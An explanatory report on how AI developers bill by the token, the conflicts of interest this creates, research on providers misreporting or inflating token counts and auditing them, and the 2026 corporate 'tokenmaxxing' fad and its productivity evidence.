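# Token revenue and safety claims at AI developers: incentives, conflicts of interest and governance

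## How AI developers are paid for tokens, and what a conflict of interest is

Large language models are computer programs that read text and write more of it. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train these models and sell access to them. Much of the industry's income comes from business customers who pay for each piece of text a model processes. The same companies warn publicly that their models could help people attack computer systems or build weapons. They also decide, mostly by themselves, when a model is safe enough to sell.

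Critics make several complaints about this arrangement. One is that developers push customers to process more text than they need. Another is that their safety warnings work as advertising, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. The most serious is that they compromise safety when enough revenue is at stake. A developer could be guilty of one without the others, but all of them arise from how developers are paid.

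### Tokens and their prices

Developers bill by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token in English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The count varies with spelling, capital letters and language, and also with the model, because models divide text differently. Anthropic changed how it divides text with Claude Opus 4.7 and warns that the same text may now produce up to 35% more tokens. A customer could therefore pay more for the same document even if the price per token stays the same.

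Input tokens (what the customer sends) and output tokens (what the model generates) have separate prices, and Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on all its models. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5, released that September for long programming and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, starts at $0.10 and $0.50, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Anthropic halves the price for work that can wait. It also discounts cached input, which is text it has stored from an earlier request. On Opus 5.5, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $4.

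Many models generate reasoning tokens while they work towards a reply, and developers bill these as output even though they aren't part of the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a sample usage record in which 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for about seven tokens for each one in the visible answer. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning but offers a summary. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Anthropic shows a summary or nothing, depending on the customer's settings, and charges for the full reasoning either way. Both companies report how many reasoning tokens they billed. If a model reaches its output limit while it is still reasoning, the customer can pay and receive no answer.

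Customers can set a hard cap on the output of each request. They can also choose an "effort" level, which guides how much the model reasons without fixing the number of tokens. Anthropic's default is "high", at which Claude almost always reasons before it answers. OpenAI's default for its older model GPT-5.5 is "medium". These defaults probably matter a good deal, because a customer who doesn't change the setting gets the developer's choice.

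### One bill, worked through

Suppose a company gives Opus 5.5 a task that involves reading 400,000 tokens and writing 60,000, or roughly 300,000 words in and 45,000 words out. Totals this large are more plausible for an agent than for a chat. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as web search, and its total grows because it repeatedly rereads its files and its own earlier steps. Most of the 45,000 words would be reasoning, code and instructions to tools.

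- Input: 400,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $1.60
- Output: 60,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $1.20
- Total: $2.80

If the model writes twice as much, the output charge rises to $2.40 and the total rises 43% to $4.00. Opus 5.5 has no surcharge for long inputs, so the other charges stay the same.

Caching makes the bill more sensitive to output. If 300,000 of the 400,000 input tokens are cached, the input costs $0.46, excluding the charge for storing the text, and the whole task costs $1.66. Doubling the output raises the total by 72%, to $2.86. In a long session, some of the output also becomes input. When a model's earlier reasoning stays in its context, Anthropic charges for that reasoning again, at the input rate, on later turns.

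The customer pays the extra $1.20 whether or not the extra tokens improve the result. A model that spends longer checking its code may catch a fault that would have taken up an engineer's afternoon, or it may repeat the same steps without making progress.

### Who gains from the extra tokens

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes the seller's side of token pricing as a principal-agent problem, the economist's model of one person delegating a task to another. The customer delegates the writing of a text to the developer but sees only what the developer passes on, while the developer sees the whole process. This creates a risk of moral hazard, because the developer can act in its own favour where the customer cannot observe it. The customer gets value from the text but none from the number of tokens used to produce it.

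In their model the developer's profit is revenue minus the cost of computing, and that cost rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. Write *p* for the price of a token and *c* for the cost of generating it. Then *n* extra tokens change the developer's profit by *n*(*p* − *c*), which is a gain whenever the price exceeds the cost. Under a flat fee the revenue stays put, and the same tokens change profit by −*nc*. (Artola Velasco and colleagues are mainly concerned with developers who misreport the count, which need cost nothing. A developer whose model really does write more has to pay for the computing, so it keeps less of the extra revenue.)

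The table applies this to the 60,000 extra tokens in the bill above, assuming that a token costs the developer half its list price and that subscribers who go past their limit also pay list price. Both assumptions are illustrative. Any cost above zero and below the price gives the same pluses and minuses.

| How the developer earns | Customer pays for the extra tokens | Effect on developer's profit | What pays the developer |
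|---|---|---|---|
| Usage-based pricing | $1.20 | +$0.60 | More tokens, while the customer stays |
| Flat subscription | Nothing | −$0.60 | Fewer tokens per answer |
| Subscription with limits | Nothing below the limit, $1.20 above it | −$0.60 below the limit, +$0.60 above it | Fewer tokens up to the limit, more beyond it |
| Advertising | Nothing | −$0.60, plus any income from further adverts | More time and visits, at few tokens each |

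Real price plans often combine a flat fee with charges for use. In March 2026, Anthropic listed its Pro subscription at $20 a month, or $17 with a yearly payment. At list price, $20 buys about seven of the $2.80 tasks. An unlimited plan at that price would lose money on any customer who used it heavily enough, so Anthropic limits use over each five-hour period and each week, and sells usage credits to subscribers who want to continue. This makes the incentive less clear. Longer answers cost Anthropic money up to the limit, but they also make subscribers reach it sooner, and those who keep reaching it may buy credits or move up to the Max plan, which started at $100. Large organisations pay mostly for use. *Claude · Anthropic*, ChangeRadar's copy of the price page from August 2026, lists the Enterprise plan at $20 a seat plus usage at the ordinary token rates. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's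 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses on usage-based fees.

Advertising differs from the other payment models because the developer earns from users' attention. Extra tokens cost the developer money unless they keep people in the conversation or bring them back. ChatGPT's recent history is a better example of this pressure to hold attention than Claude's.

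### Why a seller may still want fewer tokens

The formula *n*(*p* − *c*) leaves out how customers respond to what they pay. A business that finds Claude expensive can try a rival, and Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has also warned investors that it may have to lower its token prices.

Its behaviour in late 2026 fits that picture. Opus 5.5 went on sale at 20% below the price of its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) put the saving on typical workloads at 40%, and its *Claude Opus 5.5* product page attributes the difference partly to the model using fewer tokens per task. If the saving depended only on token prices and token counts, the count would have to fall by a quarter to get from 20% to 40%. The true fall is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic also cut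 the price of cached input by 60%. These are Anthropic's own figures for workloads it regards as typical, so they deserve some caution. Still, a company trying to inflate its customers' bills would be unlikely to advertise that its model uses fewer tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI released two cheaper GPT-6 models the same day. Seven weeks later, Anthropic cut the price of its top models from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026).

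Anthropic could want customers to use fewer tokens per task but run many more tasks, so it does not follow that it wants to sell fewer tokens in total. If a task costs 40% less, customers have to run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay the same, and a seller that cuts prices presumably expects them to run more than that.

Whether padding answers earns the developer money also depends on computing capacity. When customers want more than the data centres can process, a wasted token displaces one that somebody else would have paid for, so padding earns nothing extra. Anthropic's terms show signs of such rationing. They cap how fast each customer may send requests, give subscribers on more expensive plans priority at busy times, and offer a half-price rate for work that can wait. When machines are idle, padding can add to profit, because an extra token costs very little to generate and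 still sells at full price.

The last restraint is customers watching their bills, and how well this works depends on the customer. A large firm can run the same job at two effort levels and compare the results, but a small firm with one programmer may never find out that a 60,000-token job could have taken 30,000. OpenAI advises customers to compare the total cost of a finished task instead of the price per token, and to use the highest effort level only where their own tests show a clear benefit.

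### Interests, conflicts and harm

In the academic literature, most of it about medicine, a "conflict of interest" is a position that someone is in, though people often use the phrase as an accusation. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* adopts the political theorist Dennis Thompson's definition, which is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The now standard wording, from the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), is similar but requires only a risk of undue influence. The Institute's list of secondary interests, which Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* reproduces, includes professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as well as money.

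*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that a conflict of interest requires only the potential for bias, not any particular behaviour. A pharmacist who works for a chain of shops has a conflict even if their advice is always honest. But having an interest is not enough to create a conflict. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy link the problem to people who make expert judgments on behalf of others, and they hold that one of the two conflicting interests must have a claim to priority.

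An AI developer can have a conflict of interest even if it puts revenue first. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a paper on lessons from tobacco, does take profit to be the main motive of corporations. But when OpenAI or Anthropic judges a model safe to release, most of the people the model might affect cannot run the tests themselves and have to depend on that judgment. Safety should therefore take priority, which makes revenue the secondary interest.

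The case is weaker for token counts, because a seller has no general duty to sell less. But customers rely on the developer's judgment to the extent that they let it decide how much work the model should do by default, much as a car owner relies on a mechanic to say which parts need replacing.

An incentive, conduct that follows from it, and harm each need separate evidence. In the worked bill, the incentive is the profit on the extra $1.20. The conduct would be a decision by the developer to let the model run longer than the task requires because that brings in more money. The harm would be the customer's payment for tokens that didn't improve the work. A developer may have the incentive and not act on it, or may act on it without harming the customer if the longer reasoning happens to improve the work. A customer can also be harmed without anyone intending it, since a model may produce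 needlessly long output because of how it was trained.

### What would count as evidence

Charging by the token may lead developers to push for more use than customers need. Evidence of this would include token counts per task that rise while the quality of the work stays flat, default settings higher than customers' own tests support, or internal records of a developer rejecting a more efficient design to protect revenue. Another sign would be a developer shortening its model's answers for flat-fee subscribers but not for customers who pay by the token. Growing sales cannot settle the question, because useful products also sell more. Falling token counts at equal quality would be evidence against such a push, as would tools that make it easy to spend less. If counts rose just as fast under flat fees, where every extra token costs the developer money, the pricing would be an unlikely cause.

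Whether safety warnings help sales is harder to establish, because a warning can be both true and profitable. A jump in orders after a warning is weak evidence if the developer announced a much better model on the same day. Statements from customers or investors that the danger was their reason to buy or invest would be better evidence, as would sales material that emphasizes the danger. Warnings that drove away customers or led to stricter regulation would be evidence against the claim. Independent confirmation of the danger would show that the warning was accurate, but an accurate warning can still increase sales.

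It is hard to tell whether revenue targets change safety decisions, because nobody sees the decision a developer would have made without the money. Evidence that they do would include a developer cutting a test short to meet a launch date, or relaxing a safety rule just as the rule is about to cost it sales. Even then, the motive may be fear of falling behind a rival, which a developer with no revenue could share. Evidence on the other side would be a delay, a paused training run or a refused contract that meant giving up a known amount of revenue. This evidence is stronger when the amount is large and the developer had no other reason to wait, since holding back a model that was not ready to sell costs very little.

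## Charging for tokens that the customer cannot count

The example bill takes the number of tokens as given, but customers usually get that number from the provider, the company that runs the model and bills them for it. The provider may or may not have developed the model. If customers can't check the count, a provider could earn more by reporting tokens that the model never generated.

### One text, several token counts

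Artola Velasco and colleagues model this possibility as a principal-agent problem. A model's vocabulary contains long pieces of words, short pieces and single characters, so the same text can be spelled with different numbers of tokens. The customer therefore cannot work out the count from the text alone.

In the paper's example, a customer asks for the oldest city in the world and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could claim that the model used four tokens ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"), and the customer would see the same word.

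Under pay-per-token pricing, a provider's revenue is a constant price *r* times the number of tokens it reports, while its computing cost is about *c* for each token the model generates. If the model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, an honest provider makes a profit of 2*r* − 2*c*, and a dishonest one that reports four tokens makes 4*r* − 2*c*. Padding the answer with two more generated tokens would bring in only 4*r* − 4*c*.

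If nobody checks, the provider can keep splitting tokens until each one is a single character. OpenAI's rule of thumb is four characters to a token, so this would roughly quadruple the charge for English output.

Competition can strengthen the temptation to inflate token counts. A provider that advertises a per-token price 20% below its rival's but reports 25% more tokens earns the same amount per answer and attracts customers who compare list prices. Customers who compare the total cost of a finished task are harder to fool.

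### A provider that must show its probabilities

One remedy is to make the provider disclose the probabilities used to generate each token. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the provider's software draws one at random. Under a common method called top-p sampling, it draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, say 95%. A customer who could see these probabilities could contest any reported token outside the set, since the model could not have produced it.

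A dishonest provider would then need a longer split in which every token passes this test. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest such split is NP-hard, so no known method reliably finds it in a reasonable time when texts are long. They show that a fast method would also solve the Hamiltonian path problem, the hard problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once.

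That protects customers less than it might seem to, because a dishonest provider needs only a longer split, not the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple procedure that breaks up some of the tokens and checks whether the result is plausible. If it isn't, the provider reports the honest count. They tested the procedure on openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, using 600 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. With Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the possible overcharge reached 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, but only 1.8% at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. Over a wide range of profit margins, the extra revenue exceeded the cost of checking.

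The 11.2% overcharge comes from loose sampling and a temperature of 1.3, conditions that favor a cheating provider. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and the procedure is profitable at temperatures above 1.0, which are common in creative writing. On the 60,000 output tokens of the worked bill, an 11.2% overcharge would add about 13 cents, and a 0.28% overcharge about a third of a cent. Disclosure combined with tight sampling would therefore leave a provider little to gain from this trick.

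A trusted auditor with access to the probabilities could go further by estimating how many tokens the model would use on average to write a given text and comparing that with the reported number. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes such a test, which accumulates the differences over many answers. In simulations, it caught cheating providers within about 70 answers, while keeping the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%.

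But developers of proprietary models have a reason to refuse to disclose the probabilities, because competitors could use them to learn how a model works. A provider could also disclose false probabilities, or publish a different tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) from the one it uses internally.

### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues prefer to change how tokens are priced. The incentive to misreport disappears only if every split of a text costs the same. Any token can be split into single characters, which are also tokens, so a token's price has to equal the combined prices of its characters. The researchers prove that this is the only rule that works among those that price each token separately and add up the results. If all characters cost the same, the bill is the number of characters times a fixed price. "Damascus" has eight characters however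 the provider splits it, and the customer can count them.

Charging per character has a drawback for the provider, whose costs still depend on the number of tokens. To keep the same average margin, it can convert its old price using the average number of tokens per character in past answers. If that average is a quarter of a token, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters. Text with four characters per token still earns $20 per million tokens, but text with two earns only $10, which leaves no profit if computing also costs $10 per million tokens.

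Such losses were uncommon in the experiments. With Llama-3.2-1B, 92.4% of answers stayed profitable for a provider that started with a 20% margin, and 94.1% for one that started with 60%. The unprofitable answers had few characters per token, as answers to prompts in languages other than English often do. Charging per character would also reward developers for tokenizers that fit more text into each token.

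Charging by the character would not discourage long-winded answers, since extra words contain extra characters. The proofs and experiments do not cover how customers and rival providers would respond to a different kind of price. The experiments used only open models, though the researchers see no reason to expect proprietary ones to differ. More fundamentally, customers can count characters only in text they can see.

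### Reasoning that the customer never sees

When a provider bills for reasoning that it hides, it can overstate the number of tokens without having to find another way to split the text into tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for raising the hidden count to increase the bill without necessarily improving the answer. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) cite a single run in which OpenAI's o3 model used 111 million tokens on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, at a cost of $66,772. They calculate that overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have added more than $12,000.

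Two audits from the University of Maryland approach the problem differently. In the first, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider turns its hidden reasoning into numerical fingerprints and commits to them before the audit. The auditor checks that a sample of the fingerprints belongs to that commitment, then uses small trained models to judge whether the sampled reasoning is coherent and relevant to the answer. This second check is meant to expose filler. The audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged a tenth of the tokens. It also requires the provider's cooperation and an auditor that both sides trust.

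The second audit, PALACE, requires less from the provider. Wang and colleagues train a small model to estimate the length of the hidden reasoning from the customer's prompt and the visible answer. They count an estimate as correct if it falls within 33% of the true length. On reasoning from DeepSeek's models, their smaller Qwen-based auditor was correct for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems and 58% of programming tasks. A provider that added 20% to every count would probably pass a check this coarse on any single answer. Errors partly cancel over many answers, and this auditor's totals for whole test sets were off by 5% to 17%. The provider must still release honest examples of its reasoning to train the auditor.

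Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that a dishonest provider could evade both of these audits and the statistical one above, because each relies on evidence that the provider supplies or influences. In the worst case, they inflated hidden token counts by 1,469% on average without detection, enough to raise a $100 bill to about $1,569. They conclude that an audit needs evidence outside the provider's control.

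*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype along those lines. Each company that handles a request signs a record of it, and an auditor matches the requests the provider accepted against the charges, one for one. To show that a count belongs to a real run of the model, the provider uses either protected hardware that certifies which program ran or a cryptographic proof. With signed records alone, the system ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed, and its auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds. The prototype seems promising, but customers would benefit only if providers adopted it. It also checks that the model generated the tokens, but not that the task required them.

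### Evidence of misreporting

This research establishes that misreporting tokens would be profitable and that customers would struggle to notice it. None of it shows a major developer misreporting tokens.

There is some evidence that resellers bill inaccurately. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten gateways, services that sell access to several developers' models through one account. They counted tokens themselves, applied each gateway's published prices and compared the result with what the gateway reported. They found inaccurate billing, and some gateways had silently replaced the model the customer requested with a different one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, cite gateway billing that was off by as much as 62.8%.

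Chen and colleagues' own audit instead assumes that the provider counts correctly and tests whether it has secretly made the model's answers longer. The auditor sends each question twice, the second time with a push towards a longer answer. A service that already lengthens its answers has less room to lengthen them further. In trials on four open models, the audit caught about 85% of such cases and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal ones. It then flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. This is the most worrying field result so far, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because the researchers' definition covers any undisclosed intervention that lengthens the billed output, including one that the provider honestly believes improves the answer.

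Customers have little reason to be reassured that nobody has caught a large developer misreporting hidden reasoning tokens, since they would have little chance of detecting it. Artola Velasco and colleagues also doubt that contracts and reputation are enough to prevent misreporting, and point to carmakers that falsified emissions data. That argument seems stronger for the many small providers with little reputation to lose than for large developers, which have plenty to lose and can raise token counts without lying.

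### Lawful ways to raise the count

Anthropic openly introduced a tokenizer that produces more tokens from the same text with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It kept the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the same text could cost up to 35% more. Anthropic said the tokenizer improved how the model processes text and advised customers to measure the effect on their own work.

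Outside measurements of the increase varied with the material. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) reports 8% more tokens for a 30-page document. *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* (jellyfishresearch) cites another count by Willison, for the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, that was 46% higher and above Anthropic's stated range. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) examines usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, a large gateway, and reports that costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts. That figure may also reflect changes in how much the model writes. If Anthropic had charged by the character, it would have had to absorb the cost of the new tokenizer or raise its price openly.

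Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7 also reasons longer at higher effort levels and produces more output, which it said made the model more reliable on hard problems. In the company's own coding tests, the model still got better results for the tokens it used at every effort level. Anthropic tried to shorten the output in Claude Code, its programming agent, by instructing the model to keep most final responses under 100 words. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company withdrew the instruction after four days because a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. That drop suggests that some of the extra length was useful, at least in this case.

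The default amount of reasoning may be the most powerful of these choices. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) argues that providers have an incentive to choose the amount of reasoning strategically. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a provider that sets its token price and its default amount of reasoning together, expecting that each customer will accept the default, change it or leave.

Anthropic's changes to the default effort level in Claude Code are a real example. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to "high". On March 4 it lowered the default to "medium", because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared to freeze. The company's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. The change also made subscribers' usage limits last longer. Users soon complained that Claude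 had become less intelligent. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing capacity, which the company denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. When it released Opus 4.7 later that month, it set the default to "xhigh", a new level above "high".

A developer intent on selling as many tokens as possible would not have lowered the default. But the episode doesn't fully clear Anthropic, because some Claude Code users pay a flat fee, and shorter reasoning for them can save the company money. The cuts did not affect the API, which connects other companies' software directly to the model and charges by the token. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic planned to test high effort for Teams customers and for Enterprise customers, who pay for what they use, even though it would use more tokens.

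This pattern has innocent explanations. Frozen screens were a problem in Claude Code, and customers who connect through the API can choose their own effort level. The lower default would also have reduced Anthropic's income from Enterprise customers using Claude Code. Anthropic later raised the default for everyone, including flat-fee subscribers. The complaints are weak evidence that customers wanted to buy more tokens, because subscribers below their usage limit get the extra reasoning free.

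While the lower default was in place, Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector to remind people that they could change it, but most stayed on medium. If customers are as unlikely to change a default that is too high, a developer could sell them a lot of unnecessary reasoning while reporting every token accurately.

A bug can also make customers use more tokens than they need. On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model became forgetful, and the program kept sending text that no longer matched the cached copy. Anthropic believes this mismatch is why some subscribers' usage limits ran down unusually fast. It fixed the bug on April 10 and later reset the limits for all subscribers.

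## The 2026 push to use more tokens, and the retreat from it

Customers also deliberately increased their own token use. In early 2026, several large technology companies began to treat high token use as a sign of productivity, a practice people in the industry called "tokenmaxxing". AI developers earned more as a result, but employers seem to have started most of it.

### Token use becomes a target

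Token leaderboards began fairly sensibly. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, traces the first one he knows of to the e-commerce company Shopify in 2025. Shopify's head of engineering asked the heaviest users what they were building, and the company cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped, which caught runaway agents. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition.

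Employees at other companies did compete. Microsoft has had a similar ranking since January 2026, and one engineer there told Gergely that they wasted tokens to avoid appearing to use too little AI. The engineer asked the AI questions they could have answered faster from the documentation, and had it build features they planned to throw away. Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum monthly spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another programming tool. Some engineers met the target by asking the tools for projects unrelated to their work.

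The best-known leaderboard was at Meta, where an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". The Information reported that employees had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, and Meta took the ranking down within about two days. Engineers told Gergely Orosz that many colleagues were running agents that achieved little or nothing. One suspected that Meta wanted records of the extra use to train its own coding model.

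Gergely calculates that Meta's token use over 30 days would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens, though he expects Meta paid much less. The true cost was probably nearer $100 million. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the corporate card company Ramp showing that American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March. At that price, Meta's tokens would have cost about $69 million.

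The most extreme target came from the head of a chip company. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if a $500,000 engineer did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. The Next Web's *Rising costs of the token consumption race* points out that higher token use brings Nvidia more revenue. (Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director in November 2026, as NVIDIA announced.)

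### What the AI developers did

In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also voiced support, saying he was "excited to see what will happen with tokenmaxxing startups", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad*. OpenAI sells tokens, so Altman had an obvious interest in the practice. But he also spoke of the products such startups might build, and one approving remark does not amount to a sales campaign.

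Andrew Ng, who runs the online school DeepLearning.AI, argues more broadly in *What Comes After Tokenmaxxing?* that companies that sell tokens have a financial reason to encourage everyone to use as many as possible. He says some leading labs have spread advice on using more tokens and running more agents in parallel. He compares these labs to repair shops that recommend more oil changes than cars need, and to advertisements that show far more toothpaste on the brush than dentists advise.

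Ng also concedes that people who use more tokens tend to get more useful work done, and that the number they can use productively grows as models improve. He objects to competitions that push use beyond the point where bottlenecks elsewhere in the organization limit what gets done.

The toothpaste comparison works because oil and toothpaste are also useful products, and the problem is only how much people use. But Ng doesn't name the labs or quote their advice. Advice on running ten agents at once could be a way to sell tokens or a reasonable answer to customers who asked how to do it. Ng also has an interest of his own, since he presents DeepLearning.AI as a neutral alternative to what the developers teach.

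Developers also give discounts to large customers. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) quotes Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, as saying that these customers' contracts rarely assume unusually high spending, and that those that do come with a discount from the list price. Such a discount could tempt a customer to use more than it needs, but Kharazian thinks the contracts may lower prices without adding volume.

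Anthropic published some information that would have helped customers notice waste. According to *TokenBudgeting* (Crystal Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), its documentation put average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month, with only 10% of users spending more than $30 a day. A manager could use those figures to question an engineer who spent ten times as much. The figures also suggest that Salesforce's $100 minimum for Claude Code was not excessive in itself. Salesforce's engineers wasted tokens because the company made spending a target.

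Developers clearly had an incentive to encourage tokenmaxxing, and at least one chief executive praised it. The evidence that developers caused it is much weaker. Employers set up the leaderboards and minimums, and they paid for the tokens.

### What the extra tokens produced

Whether companies used too many tokens depends on what they got for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that did not limit token use. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests, which are sets of changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they are added. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

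The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a rise of 109%. AI probably accounts for only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers believe these two methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

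The developers do not seem to have gamed the measure. Their pull requests became larger, which would not happen if they were splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and the extra days they worked each month explain at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewers' workload doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose to 84%. Developers did not undo merged changes any more often than before, but that measure of quality would miss many faults.

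Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Some of this increase may come from developers switching from Cursor, which the company stopped using in February 2026 and whose costs are not included in these figures.

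The tenfold rise may not have been wasteful, because it started from very little. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, it accounts for about 14 of the 44.3 monthly pull requests. Each of those 14 cost about $61 in tokens, probably no more than an hour of an engineer's pay, though the extra reviewing adds to the cost. The company may well have got good value for its roughly $10,300 per developer per year, which is about 4% of the $250,000 that Jensen Huang wanted each of his engineers to use.

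These results come from one company, and he and his colleagues regard them as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. The company didn't assign the tools at random, so the developers most eager to use them may differ from the rest. Output grew most among the heaviest users, which fits Ng's concession, but the reason may be that productive developers use more AI.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a much larger group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and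 published 30% more releases (finished versions users can install).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. At that elasticity, if a stage of production depends equally on code and human effort, and human effort stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises the stage's output by about 24%. Even unlimited code could raise it by only 26%. This example is a simplification, since their model has several stages in sequence. Past a certain point, then, more tokens add almost no output until people can review faster or leave more of the reviewing to AI.

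The researchers also checked four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, or users had not found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of business spending on tokens. It also measures the effect of adopting a tool, so it cannot show what a user on a token leaderboard gained from their last million tokens.

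Quartz cited this study's figures, a 741% increase in code and a 20% increase in releases, to argue that tokenmaxxing produced activity without much output. Both figures cover only agents that work alongside a developer. A 20% increase in releases could still be worth paying for, depending on the price.

### The price of a finished task

That price depends on both the number of tokens the work takes and the price per token. If the price of output falls 40%, from $20 to $12 per million tokens, the 60,000 output tokens in the worked bill cost $0.72 instead of $1.20. But if a newer model reasons for longer and writes 100,000 tokens, the customer pays $1.20 again.

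Falling token prices therefore don't show that finished work is getting cheaper. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast list prices fell between January 2025 and July 2026 for models of equal capability. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability and fits the equation log *p* = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*, where *p* is a model's price per token, *θ* is its capability and *δ* varies by month. The change in *δ* is the change in log price at constant capability.

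Zhu's main estimate is that that price fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from newer models that offered more capability at similar prices. A company that moves its staff to each new top model may therefore get better work without a smaller bill. The index stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026, as tokenmaxxing took off.

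Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. Two versions of the calculation show a rise and a third shows a fall, but all three are uncertain enough that the price may not have changed. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a result on this question that appeared in the paper's first version. The paper also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data cover too few of the same models to test it. The data also exclude the discounts that large customers receive.

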